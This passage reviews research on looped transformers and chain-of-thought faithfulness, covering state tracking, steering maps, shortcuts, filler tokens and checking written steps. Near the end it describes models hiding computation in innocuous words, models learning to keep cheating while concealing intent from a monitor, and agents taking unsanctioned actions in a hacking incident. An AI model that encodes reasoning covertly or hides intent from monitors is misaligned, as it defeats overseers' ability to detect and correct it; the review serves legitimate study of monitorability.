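In the decoupled loop, the next step works only if the state it uses is recent. Liang and colleagues copied the vector for the second entity of a walk to the front of the computation, at position 5. The model should then apply the relation at position 6 to this entity. They scored this by the highest average probability that the correct result reached in the remaining passes.

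| Copied vector | Score for the next step |
|---|---|
| Newly computed | 0.650 |
| Same position, five passes later | 0.038 |
| Five passes later, plus the average difference between new and old vectors | 0.698 |
| Newly computed, minus that difference | 0.031 |

The logit lens still decoded the entity correctly from the old vector in 96.9% of cases, but the vector had lost a property that the next step needs. Adding a single fixed direction restored that property. The same direction also worked on an entity from another position and at steps beyond the training range.

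The vector at the position that receives the state must also have been updated from its initial value. Resetting the vector at position 6 to that value lowered the score for a newly computed entity from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the relation was decodable with near certainty.

Old states also stopped being usable in two more decoupled loops trained on other graphs. In one, the logit lens decoded the old entity in every case, but the score fell from 0.612 to 0.050. In the other, the old entity was decodable in only 65.6% of cases, so both usability and decodability had declined.

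In an ordinary transformer that writes its steps, later tokens can attend to an earlier token but cannot change the vectors stored for it. A looped transformer, by contrast, runs its hidden states through the whole block again in every pass, whether or not they are still needed.

### Steering the next pass

If the incoming hidden state determines what the block does, changing that state should change what the block computes, even with the same weights. Wu and colleagues tested this on a six-pass model that had completed its eight-arrow walk. They froze the block and trained a linear map to apply to the hidden states before one more pass. The map acts on each position's vector separately and cannot move information between positions, so the frozen block still has to look up the arrows.

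The additional pass gave the next node on the walk in 48.2% of cases without the map. Adding the map raised accuracy to 99.6% on graphs that were not used to train either the model or the map. A second map, trained to advance two nodes in a single additional pass, reached 98.2%.

Attention weights account for much of the effect. Wu and colleagues took the attention weights from a run with the two-node map and put them into a run with the one-node map, leaving the content at each position unchanged. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse exchange raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models that the researchers selected because the models' walks had shown both speeds, so the effect may be weaker in a typical model.

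The map seems to select among operations that the block has already learned. In each of five pairs of models, one model was trained only on the final answer, and the other had a target for every pass, one node further each time. A one-node map reached 100% accuracy on the models with step supervision, compared with 66.5% on the others. A two-node map did better on the models trained only on final answers, with 50.5% compared with 13.2%. Step supervision made the block reliable at taking a single step per pass, but made other operations harder to elicit.

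Steering also works on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters that makes four passes. Wu and colleagues asked the model who holds a letter after it has been passed between several people. They fine-tuned the model on up to four transfers, then froze it and trained a map on up to eight. For eight transfers, the steered model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly, and the unsteered model answered none correctly. The steered model had only four passes for the eight transfers, so it cannot have handled just one transfer per pass.

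A steered loop soon becomes inaccurate. Applying the one-node map twice in a row gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but after a third application accuracy was 56.3%. Maps trained for repeated use worked for longer, but not indefinitely. For one of the parity models, such a map raised average accuracy on strings of 101 to 500 bits from 45% to 74%, mostly by correcting the drift in timing. On strings of 505 to 1,000 bits, it lowered accuracy.

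### Why errors persist on very long inputs

The matched loop in Liang and colleagues' graph task was right on all inputs of 12 tokens, 70.3% of those with 20 tokens and 1.6% of those with 30. A constant error rate beyond the eleventh relation cannot explain this decline, because accuracy that fell to 70.3% at 20 tokens would then fall only to about 45% at 30.

Longer inputs also cause mistakes in the early steps. In a separate sample of 30-token inputs, the first mistake came on average at about the eighth pass, although the model had trained on up to 11 relations. Anil and colleagues' parity scratchpads also had mistakes in their early steps when the strings were long.

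To locate the problem, Liang and colleagues built pairs of inputs with the same start and the same first 19 relations, then added ten more relations to one input in each pair. The shared relations had identical vectors in both runs because they came before the extra ones. Only the answer position, which comes last, could attend to the extra relations. On steps 12 to 19, the model found the right entity in 5.5% of cases on the longer inputs. When the researchers replaced the answer position's vector with the one from the shorter input, just before the step they were testing, accuracy rose to 83.6%.

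The replacement also increased the share of one head's attention on the relation it needed, from 6% to 43%. The low share before the replacement looks like the problem Huang, Wen and colleagues analyzed for written steps, where irrelevant clauses take a growing share of the attention. The marker that distinguishes a relation that is due from one already used was also only a third as strong at relation 23 as at relation 11.

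The decoupled loop also became less accurate as the number of relations grew. With the best number of passes for each length, its accuracy was 96.9% with 11 relations, 40.6% with 19 and 3.1% with 29. More passes did not help, and with 19 relations accuracy was 23.4% after 30 passes.

Once the matched loop made a mistake, it almost never recovered. Among 64 walks of 20 tokens, 21 had an error early enough to leave room for recovery. Two briefly returned to the right path, but neither stayed on it. One walk still ended with the right answer. All 64 walks of 30 tokens went wrong, and none ended correctly.

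The task is part of the reason. As in S5, no relation resets the state, so a model that continues correctly from a wrong entity stays wrong. To recover, it would have to go back to an earlier entity and repeat the failed step. By then, the matched loop has overwritten its earlier entities. The decoupled loop may still contain them, but in the aged form that the next step cannot use.

The models did not continue correctly from their mistakes either. In Lee's look-up-table system, a misread swap left a wrong but definite state. In the matched loop on 30 tokens, however, the top-ranked entity at the model's first mistake had an average probability of only 3.5%, and the model's next prediction followed from that entity in 2 of 64 cases. The probability was spread over many entities, so the next relation had no clear entity to act on.

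### Right answers without the intended states

Correct answers on longer inputs do not prove that a loop has gone through the intended states. Liang and colleagues found that several models answered correctly well beyond the training lengths, even though most of the intermediate states were hard to find in the models' hidden states. This is possible in some tasks because later operations make earlier states irrelevant.

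For example, polynomial iteration can use the rule s → sx + 1 modulo 10, where x is the next multiplier. Suppose the last two multipliers are 2 and 5.

| Earlier state | After multiplying by 2 and adding 1 | After multiplying by 5 and adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 36, so 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 46, so 6 |
| 8 | 17, so 7 | 36, so 6 |

The result is always 6, because 5(2s + 1) + 1 = 10s + 6, and 10s is 0 modulo 10. The first operation merges the ten possible states into five, and the second merges those five into one. A model that finds 2 followed by 5 can restart from 6 and ignore the earlier multipliers, however long the list is.

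Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give the general rule that the operation merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and the modulus. Modulo 10, the multipliers 1, 3, 7 and 9 have no common factor with 10 greater than 1, so they rearrange the states without merging any.

With a prime modulus, every multiplier except 0 rearranges the states. Multiplying by 0 and adding 1 always gives 1, so a single 0 erases the past. Liang and Pan exclude 0 in their proof by drawing multipliers from 1 up to the modulus minus 1. Liang and colleagues allow any integer modulo M, so a 0 can occasionally reset the state. They call the steps for a prime modulus reversible only when the multiplier is not 0. If the modulus were 11 and all multipliers were equally likely, a reset would occur about once every 11 steps. The answer depends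 on every multiplier since the last reset.

Merging goes together with success on longer inputs, but not perfectly. The table shows which models generalized.

| Modulus | Type | Matched loop | Decoupled loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Prime | Yes | No |
| 19 and 29 | Prime | No | No |
| 25, 30, 35 and 40 | Composite | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | Composite | Yes | No |

Judging by the logit lens, the matched loop solved the tasks modulo 11 and modulo 50 differently. The correct intermediate states were decodable through most of the computation modulo 11, but became clear only near the end modulo 50. This may be enough because, by calculation, the answer modulo 50 depends on average on only the last nine or ten multipliers when they are random, as their product usually contains the factors 2, 5 and 5. A model that handles about ten steps well could therefore answer many much longer problems without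 tracking the earlier states.

The decoupled loop is another example. On finite-state composition with 16 states and eight tables, half of them permutations, it gave the final state a high probability at input lengths of 8, 15 and 20, but many of the earlier states were barely decodable.

Liang and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts. When only the last few operations matter, they are also shortcuts in depth, because the number of steps needed stops growing with the input. Unlike the counting shortcut for parity, they can work at almost any length, but they are still not general rules. A model that relied on merging modulo 10 would fail on a long list containing only the multipliers 1, 3, 7 and 9. A random list of 20 multipliers has this form about once in 90 million, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss the problem.

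The evidence for the missing states comes only from the logit lens. A model could store an earlier state in a form its output layer cannot read, and Liang and colleagues did not use patching to rule this out in the tasks with merging. They also note that merging does not determine what a model learns. The matched loop generalized on every version of graph traversal, where nothing merges. In finite-state composition, the decoupled loop succeeded with eight tables and failed with 16, whether half or all of them were permutations.

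Liang and Pan's study of CODI, a different kind of model, supports the explanation. CODI produces a fixed number of vectors before its answer instead of written steps. On problems modulo 50, it formed the intermediate states when there were two or three steps. From four steps on, only the last one or two states before the answer were reliably decodable, and giving the model up to 20 vectors did not change this. Modulo 41, a prime, even those states disappeared and accuracy dropped sharply. The same contrast appeared with random tables when Liang and Pan varied how many of the tables merged states.

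### Passes in larger language models

For ordinary text, there is no list of correct states to compare each pass with, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones. The layers of an ordinary language model tend to do different work at different depths. Some combine information from many tokens, the middle layers contain the most useful summary of the text, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token.

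The researchers found that a looped model often goes through such a sequence within every pass. In these models, a pass is more like a complete run of a small language model revising the previous draft than a single look-up in a transition table. Ouro developed this organization even though it was trained as a looped model from the start. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, combined information in a pattern unlike that of any ordinary model the researchers knew.

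In three of the four models Blayney and colleagues studied, the hidden states also settled. Each layer of the block approached its own fixed point, so further passes repeated the same cycle of states with nearly the same attention weights. By contrast, the matched loop's attention has to move to a new relation in every pass. A loop that has settled can keep running indefinitely without harm, but it no longer computes anything new. The researchers leave open whether such stability helps or restricts reasoning.

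The fourth model, a version of Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters, did not settle, and the roles of its layers drifted when it ran for more passes than in training. Blayney and colleagues reproduced this contrast in small models by varying how strongly the old state carries over to the next pass. The layers kept their roles for up to 128 passes when the carry-over factor was 0.25. With a factor of 1, the roles drifted and text prediction got worse beyond the training maximum of 16 passes.

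In an earlier study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and had it answer without writing any steps. If the passes worked as steps, the 6 should become prominent in the hidden states before the 7. On 67 problems that the model solved, the intermediate and final results both quickly became more prominent in the first few passes, and the intermediate result did not come first.

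Their results also depend on the method used to read the vectors. The logit lens gave unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships" for the output of the block's last layer. The researchers got digits when they sent the same vectors through the model's final layers, which normally process them after the loop, before decoding them. The logit lens worked better for the block's first layer. Lu and colleagues therefore do not rule out that the model takes intermediate steps that neither method can detect.

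Extra passes did not replace written steps for Huginn. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped improving. With written steps and 64 passes, its accuracy reached 24.9% under strict scoring.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already ranked first after the first pass and stayed there. Most of the later change in the probabilities only strengthened the lead of the token already ranked first. Huginn was the exception. Its top-ranked tokens settled gradually, with 33% fixed after the first pass and 90% only after eight to eleven. Because many tokens in any text are easy to predict, these averages could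 hide a few difficult tokens for which the later passes matter a great deal.

The best number of passes also depended on training. The two basic versions of Ouro, which were trained with four passes, predicted the next token best after three or four and got worse with a fifth and sixth. Two versions with additional training for reasoning mostly did best after one or two. Olszowiec and colleagues say the basic version learned "a four-step pipeline".

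The models' top choice changed between passes about as often on hard mathematics problems as on easy ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest levels. But the models were writing out their answers, so a harder problem could lead to more text without needing more work per token.

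## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A scratchpad shows a model's intermediate states as text, whereas researchers have to decode a looped transformer's states before they can test what those states do. But a model can write correct steps and still work out its answer in some other way. Written steps are faithful if they cause the answer. To test this, researchers change one written state, let the model continue, and check whether the later states and the answer change as the transition table requires.

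### Flipping one state of 1011

The running parities of 1011 are 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose a researcher changes the second parity to 0 and lets the model write the rest. The last two input bits are both 1, so a model that uses the written parity will write 1, then 0, and answer "even". A model that instead counts the ones in the input will still write 0, then 1, and answer "odd".

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Answer |
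|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scratchpad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| Edited, model uses the written state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Even |
| Edited, model counts the ones in the input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Odd |

A model could also write 1 and 0 after the edit but still answer "odd". The test therefore has to cover the later states as well as the answer.

The effect an edit should have depends on the task. In parity, an edit should reverse every later state, whereas changing a carry in an addition problem usually affects only one digit of the sum. An unchanged result counts against faithfulness only if it should have changed under the task's rule. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the decision, such as a grading scheme that adds up the scores for each item. It also runs the reverse test, correcting a mistake in the model's intermediate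 result and checking whether the decision follows the correction.

### When a model learns to ignore a correct step

Checking that the steps and the answer are correct is not enough, because a model that ignores its steps can get both right. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when this happens. They trained three-layer transformers on short calculations modulo 97, such as

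2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

If someone changes the 18 in the written step to 20, a model that uses that step answers 1, while a model that goes back to the original problem still answers 96.

When the training data contain no errors, finishing from the written step and starting again both always give the right answer, so the data do not favour either method. The models still learned to use the written step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because using the written step takes one operation instead of two.

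They then replaced some of the intermediate numbers in the training data with random ones, but left the final answers correct. The models tolerated a little of this noise. Above a threshold, the models switched to computing the answer from the problem, which had become more reliable than the intermediate numbers. The threshold was higher for problems with three operations than for those with two.

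A single model could also stop using the written steps during training. In one model trained with errors in 1% of the problems and 10% of the written steps, the answers at first depended on the step. Later, they became uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and eventually they no longer depended on the step. Longer training therefore made the model's text less faithful.

### The automaton inside a model that writes states

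Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the transition table inside trained GPT-2-style transformers. They used three groups with 60 elements each, including A5 and a counter modulo 60. The model reads a list of group elements, then writes the running product after each one.

Patching showed that the feed-forward layers do most of the computation. Attention brings the current input element to the position of the latest written state, and the last few feed-forward layers produce the next state. With 60 states and 60 inputs, the transition table has 3,600 entries, and each state is the result of exactly 60 of them. Zhang and colleagues found neurons that become active mainly for the entries leading to one state. They assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state this way, and 15.5% matched their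 state's 60 entries perfectly.

Prompts that lead to the same state activated nearly the same neurons, even if the inputs differed, while prompts that lead to different states activated almost entirely separate sets. One would expect this of a network that has stored the transition table and looks up one entry per written state.

The researchers also put false states into the scratchpad. False states before the latest one barely reduced accuracy, which is consistent with a model that uses only the latest state and the current input. When the latest state was false, accuracy on the next one fell to 0.017. A model that applied the table to the false state would score zero, because in a group two different states never lead to the same next state under the same input. But random guessing, with a one in sixty chance of being right, would also score about 0.017, so this score alone does not show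 that the model used the false state.

Training on scratchpads with such errors raised the accuracy to 0.896. The model's vectors then contained the true previous state even when the written one was false. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the true state from its own vectors at the previous step. This makes the model more robust, but the written state no longer determines the next one. By the test with 1011, such a model is less faithful than one that carries the mistake forward.

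In another version, the training scratchpads randomly left out some states. A simple classifier could then read the next three states from the vector at the latest position. The model can thus compute states several steps beyond the last one it has written.

These models used the written states but did not learn a general rule. After training on sequences of up to 20 elements, they got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30.

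### Testing steps in a pretrained model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, 2026) applied a similar test to Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. The prompt gives facts about invented names, and the model follows a chain of two to six relations, writing down each name it reaches. For every step, the researchers prepared a version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name. They knew which final answer should follow from each change.

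The researchers then copied the model's vectors for the changed step into the original run, without altering the text. The model gave exactly the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when they copied the same vectors to a random position. When they edited the written name instead, the model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates faithfulness. But the gap may be partly because replacing vectors is a weaker intervention than editing the text. They replaced the vectors at one layer, so the layers below still held the original name. Even when they patched the fact in the prompt that determines the step, only 83% of the answers changed as predicted.

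The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps as the chains grew. The share of patched steps that led to the predicted answer fell from 68.4% with two relations to 29.7% with six, while in the larger model it stayed between 75% and 79%.

### Dots in place of steps

Some models benefit from extra tokens that have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), small transformers wrote a row of dots before their answer. One task was to decide whether a list contains three entries that sum to zero in every digit, modulo 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since their tens digits (1 + 7 + 2) and units digits (0 + 3 + 7) both sum to 10.

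The dots give the network more positions to compute in. The four entries form six pairs, so six dots can each hold the sum of one pair.

| Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Does a remaining entry complete it to 00? |
|---|---|---|
| 01 and 10 | 11 | No |
| 01 and 73 | 74 | No |
| 01 and 27 | 28 | No |
| 10 and 73 | 83 | Yes, 27 |
| 10 and 27 | 37 | Yes, 73 |
| 73 and 27 | 90 | Yes, 10 |

One layer can compute all the sums, the next can check for a matching third entry, and the answer position can check whether there was a match at any dot. On lists of 12 entries with three digits each, a four-layer model with dots reached 100% accuracy. Without dots, it reached 66%, close to chance, although it trained for five times as many passes through the data. On a second task, counting pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written steps.

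The models learned this method only if half of the training examples spelled out the pair sums. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots, and training on written steps that built on one another did not help either. The network processes all the dots at once, so they add parallel work but no sequential depth. A transformer with polynomially many dots can therefore still solve only problems in TC0.

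Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler. Some newer models benefit from it without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in text, could also write the filler itself. When the prompt asked it not to reason in words, counting to 25 before answering raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 45.8%.

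To test whether the models used what they stored at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues copied those vectors from one problem to another. In one test, the model had to add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death. With the copied vectors, it gave the full answer to the problem they came from in 13% of cases, and that answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking. So the stored content influences the answer, although copying it seldom replaces the answer completely.

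The intermediate values could be recovered from the model's vectors at the filler dots, though not from the dots themselves. The researchers used the logit lens to list candidate values at these positions and had a language model choose among them, which recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. The values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately. This suggests that the model spread its ordinary computation over more positions instead of working through steps as it would in writing.

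### Traces from the wrong maze

Unlike dots, a trace that resembles reasoning can mislead a reader. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the model wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing each cell the search considers and its estimated cost. The researchers could check every operation in the trace with a program.

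They then shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search trace from a different maze. All the models in the table trained on 500,000 mazes and were tested on new mazes of the same type.

| Mazes | Text before the path in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | No trace |
| Without loops | Search through the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
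| Without loops | Search through another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Search through the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Search through another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

The wrong traces helped at least as much as the right ones. They had no connection with the maze, so they cannot have helped by showing how to solve it. They may have worked like filler. The model also writes the path one move at a time, which gives it some sequential steps regardless of the trace.

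In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the traces between mazes lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the model needs consistent traces more than meaningful ones. If most traces match their mazes, a model has reason to rely on them, and the few wrong ones then lower its accuracy.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths did not make valid traces more common. On the mazes with random walls, the share of correct paths from the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

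Validity differs from faithfulness. One illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid even if the model used the rest, and a model can write a valid trace and then ignore it. The swapped traces are clearer evidence because their text could not have contained the solution.

### Why some tasks need the written steps

Swapped traces cannot work for every task. He and colleagues prove that on long products in the group A5, a transformer can do practically no better than guessing unless it uses the content of its chain.

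1. Just as a TC0 circuit can simulate one run of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, it can simulate any fixed number of runs, one after the other.
2. No TC0 circuits compute products in A5 correctly at every length. This is the unproven part. The researchers assume slightly more than that TC0 and NC1 differ, namely that the circuits fail on at least one input at every sufficiently large length.
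3. If such circuits cannot solve every input, they can solve random inputs only at the guessing rate of one in sixty, plus a negligible amount.
4. Suppose someone replaces the finished chain with text that does not depend on it, such as dots. The new text and the answer then take only a fixed number of runs, so accuracy cannot exceed the guessing rate by more than that amount.
5. If the model is accurate with its own chain, its advantage over guessing must therefore come from what the chain contains.

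The third step is surprising, since a method that fails on a few inputs could still do well on most. It works because any A5 product can be disguised as a random one. To disguise a·b·c, draw four random elements p, q, r and s, and compute p⁻¹aq, q⁻¹br and r⁻¹cs. Each of these factors looks completely random, whatever a, b and c are. In their product, q and r cancel, which leaves p⁻¹(abc)s. Multiplying by p on the left and s⁻¹ on the right then gives abc.

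A circuit that did slightly better than chance on random inputs could solve many disguised copies of one hard problem in parallel. Its wrong answers might cluster, but we could still find the right one by using a stored table of the circuit's typical errors. This correction relies on the fact that A5 does not break down into smaller groups. The combined circuit would still have constant depth and solve every input, which contradicts the second step.

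In experiments, four-layer transformers that wrote every running product solved all A5 problems with up to 128 factors. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the rate expected from guessing. Models trained further with rewards only for the final answer reached 71% to 80% with their chains and also fell to the guessing rate without them.

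### What the argument leaves open

The theorem concerns inputs that are long relative to the number of layers. Without written steps, models with two layers could track about 8 factors, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. A large language model has many more layers, so most products of ordinary length are not too hard for it in principle.

Models may still need their written steps on short problems for reasons other than circuit depth. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a list of rotations, with a table of what each does, and asked for an object's final orientation. With its chain, Qwen3-32B got 62% of problems right with four rotations and 29% with eight. With dots in place of the chain, no model scored above 3%. But the models did equally badly without a chain on the two solvable groups, whose products a constant-depth circuit can compute, so circuit depth cannot explain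 the failure on four rotations.

The theorem also does not establish that each sentence in a chain matters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the whole chain with other text lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, while shuffling its sentences lowered it by at most 4.5. A complete chain usually states the answer somewhere, and the model can find it whatever order the sentences are in. With the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and 38% of these half-chains already contained the answer. Such tests show that the model reads its answer from the text, but not whether the earlier sentences led to that answer. Testing that requires editing an earlier step and letting the model continue, as with 1011.

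Most importantly, written steps can be necessary without meaning what they appear to mean. Suppose a model reasons in fluent sentences and starts a sentence with "so" when the running parity is even and "thus" when it is odd. Erasing the text would destroy the model's accuracy, and swapping the two words would reverse its answer. The text would pass both tests, yet a person reading the sentences for their meaning would miss the computation. The theorem allows this because it limits only what a model can do without the content of its chain, whatever form that content takes.

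Such a code may be hard for a model to develop. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to evade a monitor without substantial help when a task requires a chain of thought. The argument that a model needs written steps also weakens if it can do the sequential work elsewhere. A looped transformer, for example, can keep the steps in its hidden states if its number of passes grows with the problem.

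### How far the reasoning of deployed models can be read

Researchers studying large deployed models rarely know which steps a problem requires, so they test whether the text mentions something known to have influenced the answer, or whether a monitor reading it can detect bad behavior. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into prompts and checked whether reasoning models' written steps mentioned using them. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of the results, the rate was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. Also in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong training against a monitor can teach a model to keep cheating while hiding its intention from the text.

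Developers' reports from 2026 describe a decline in chain-of-thought monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three companies published. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but described its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

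Looping may be part of the reason in OpenAI's case. In September, Fortune's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that the model repeats layers in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the architecture.

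In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what might make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It measured how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well the model can control what it writes in one. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect this monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

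Written reasoning is still useful to monitors. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system, had it been running, would probably have caught the unsanctioned actions of AI agents in a hacking incident involving the company Hugging Face. Companies are harder to compare, because they mostly use private tests. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, including how readable the text is, how faithful it is and how much it helps a monitor that already sees the model's actions. Each indicator has been reported by at least one company, but no company has reported all five.

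## Whether a written or repeated rule is easier to check and extract

Written reasoning steps make it easy for a monitor to check whether a model's answer to a single input is right. They help with two other tasks only under conditions that many trained models do not meet. One is checking that the model's rule works for every input, including inputs of untested lengths. The other is extracting the rule, which means turning what the model has learned into a transition table or a short program that people can study and run without the model.

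### Checking one run

Suppose a model writes the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1 for the string 1011. A checker who knows the transition table compares each written state with the one the table gives for the previous state and the input bit. The first step goes from state 0 to state 1 on input 1, which matches the table. If all four steps match and the answer agrees with the last state, the answer is right. This check works even if the steps are not faithful to how the model found the answer.

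Checking a written parity computation takes as many look-ups as solving the problem, but they no longer have to happen in order because the model has already written down the state each one needs. A thousand people could each check one of a thousand swaps in S5 at the same time. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check a written S5 computation, although it cannot carry one out unless TC0 equals NC1. The check also locates the first mistake, which can't be found from a wrong final answer alone.

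The looped networks that output the running parity at every position allow the same check. If a model gives only the final answer, the checker has to redo the whole calculation. How easy a single run is to check therefore depends on whether the output contains the intermediate states, not on whether the model wrote them one by one or computed them in a loop.

### Four transitions and an induction

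Testing only a model's inputs and outputs cannot establish that it follows a rule at all lengths. There are 2ⁿ bit strings of length n, so a complete test at length 40 takes about 1.1 trillion runs and gives no guarantee for length 41. With a scratchpad, four tests are enough if three premises hold.

1. Each state the model writes depends only on the previous written state and the next input symbol, and the model stops after the last symbol.
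2. A reader can tell which state each token stands for, and the meaning is the same throughout the text.
3. The steps cause the answer, because the model takes it from the last written state.

The proof is by induction. The starting state 0 is correct for the empty string. Suppose the state after k symbols is correct. By the first premise, the model's next state depends only on that state and the next bit, which have four possible combinations. If the model has passed a test of all four, the state after k + 1 symbols is also correct. So the state is correct at every length, and by the third premise the answer is too.

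The number of tests depends on the size of the transition table, not the length of the input. Adding two numbers takes 200 tests. S5 with the 11 moves that Wang and colleagues used takes 1,320, one for each pair of arrangement and move. A model that counts the ones can't be checked this way, because a tester can't infer its answer for 27 ones from its answer for 26.

Nearly all the remaining difficulty is in showing that the premises are true. The first must hold at every length, so the model has to find the right symbol as reliably at step 500 as at step 5. Passing four tests on short strings does not establish that.

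### When the lookup fails

Anil and colleagues' scratchpad models would have passed all four tests at the training lengths, but on longer strings they often made mistakes within the first few steps. Although the table was correct, the induction would have led to a false conclusion about the longer strings.

One can test the first premise by ending many different histories with the same state and next symbol, including long histories and ones with deliberate errors. The model should write the same next state every time. A model that counts the ones in the input fails this test, as does one that has learned to recover the true state when the written one is wrong. The test covers only a sample of histories.

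Even a rare error matters over a long run. If the model gets each step wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others, it completes about 60% of 512-step runs without an error (0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60). To complete 99% of them, it can make only about one error in 50,000 steps. If a test of 300 such runs, or about 150,000 independent steps, finds no errors, the error rate is below 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence. This estimate is valid only for runs of about the tested length, because longer inputs can raise the error rate of every step.

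Checking only the final answer also misses some errors. In parity, two wrong flips cancel. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, about 68% of 512-step runs end with the right answer, but only 60% have every step right. About 8% of runs therefore reach the right answer through faulty steps, which can be found only by checking the steps.

A designer can also enforce the first premise instead of testing for it. Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad partly enforces it by hiding everything except the question and the latest state, though the model still has to find the next symbol in the question. A surrounding program could enforce it fully by giving the model only one state and one symbol at each step. The model would then have only four possible inputs, so if it always picks its most probable output, four tests would cover everything it can do and the induction would be a complete proof.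 The drawback is that the program, not the model, would control the order in which the symbols are read and when to stop.

The other two premises are easier to ensure in a scratchpad than in free text. Training on a set format fixes what each token stands for, whereas fluent sentences can encode a state without a reader noticing. Models can also learn to ignore a correct written step, as the faithfulness experiments showed. If only the final answer ignores the steps, a user can read the answer from the last state instead.

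### The same premises for a loop

In a looped transformer, researchers first have to decode the states. Progress-aligned recurrence makes this fairly easy, because Wang and colleagues train the model's final layers to read out the state after k operations from pass k. If a loop is trained only on final answers, researchers have to find the states, work out which operation each pass performs, and check whether the next pass uses what they decoded. A state can be decodable but no longer usable, and one pass need not correspond to one input symbol.

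Liang and colleagues measured how well a single step works in their decoupled loop. They trained it on walks with at most 11 relations, ran it on walks with 14, and copied in the vector for an entity from another walk. The entity decoded at the next position was the expected one in 90.6% of cases when the copy was at position 5, but in only 56.25% when it was at position 12. Copying vectors is an imperfect test, but an induction requires a step that works equally well at every position, and this one seems to get worse at later positions.

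Hidden states are also harder to check than written ones, because there are only two parity tokens but far too many possible vectors to test them all. The induction therefore has to be about regions of vectors. It must show that whenever the incoming vector lies in the region for "odd", the outgoing vector lies in the region for the correct next state.

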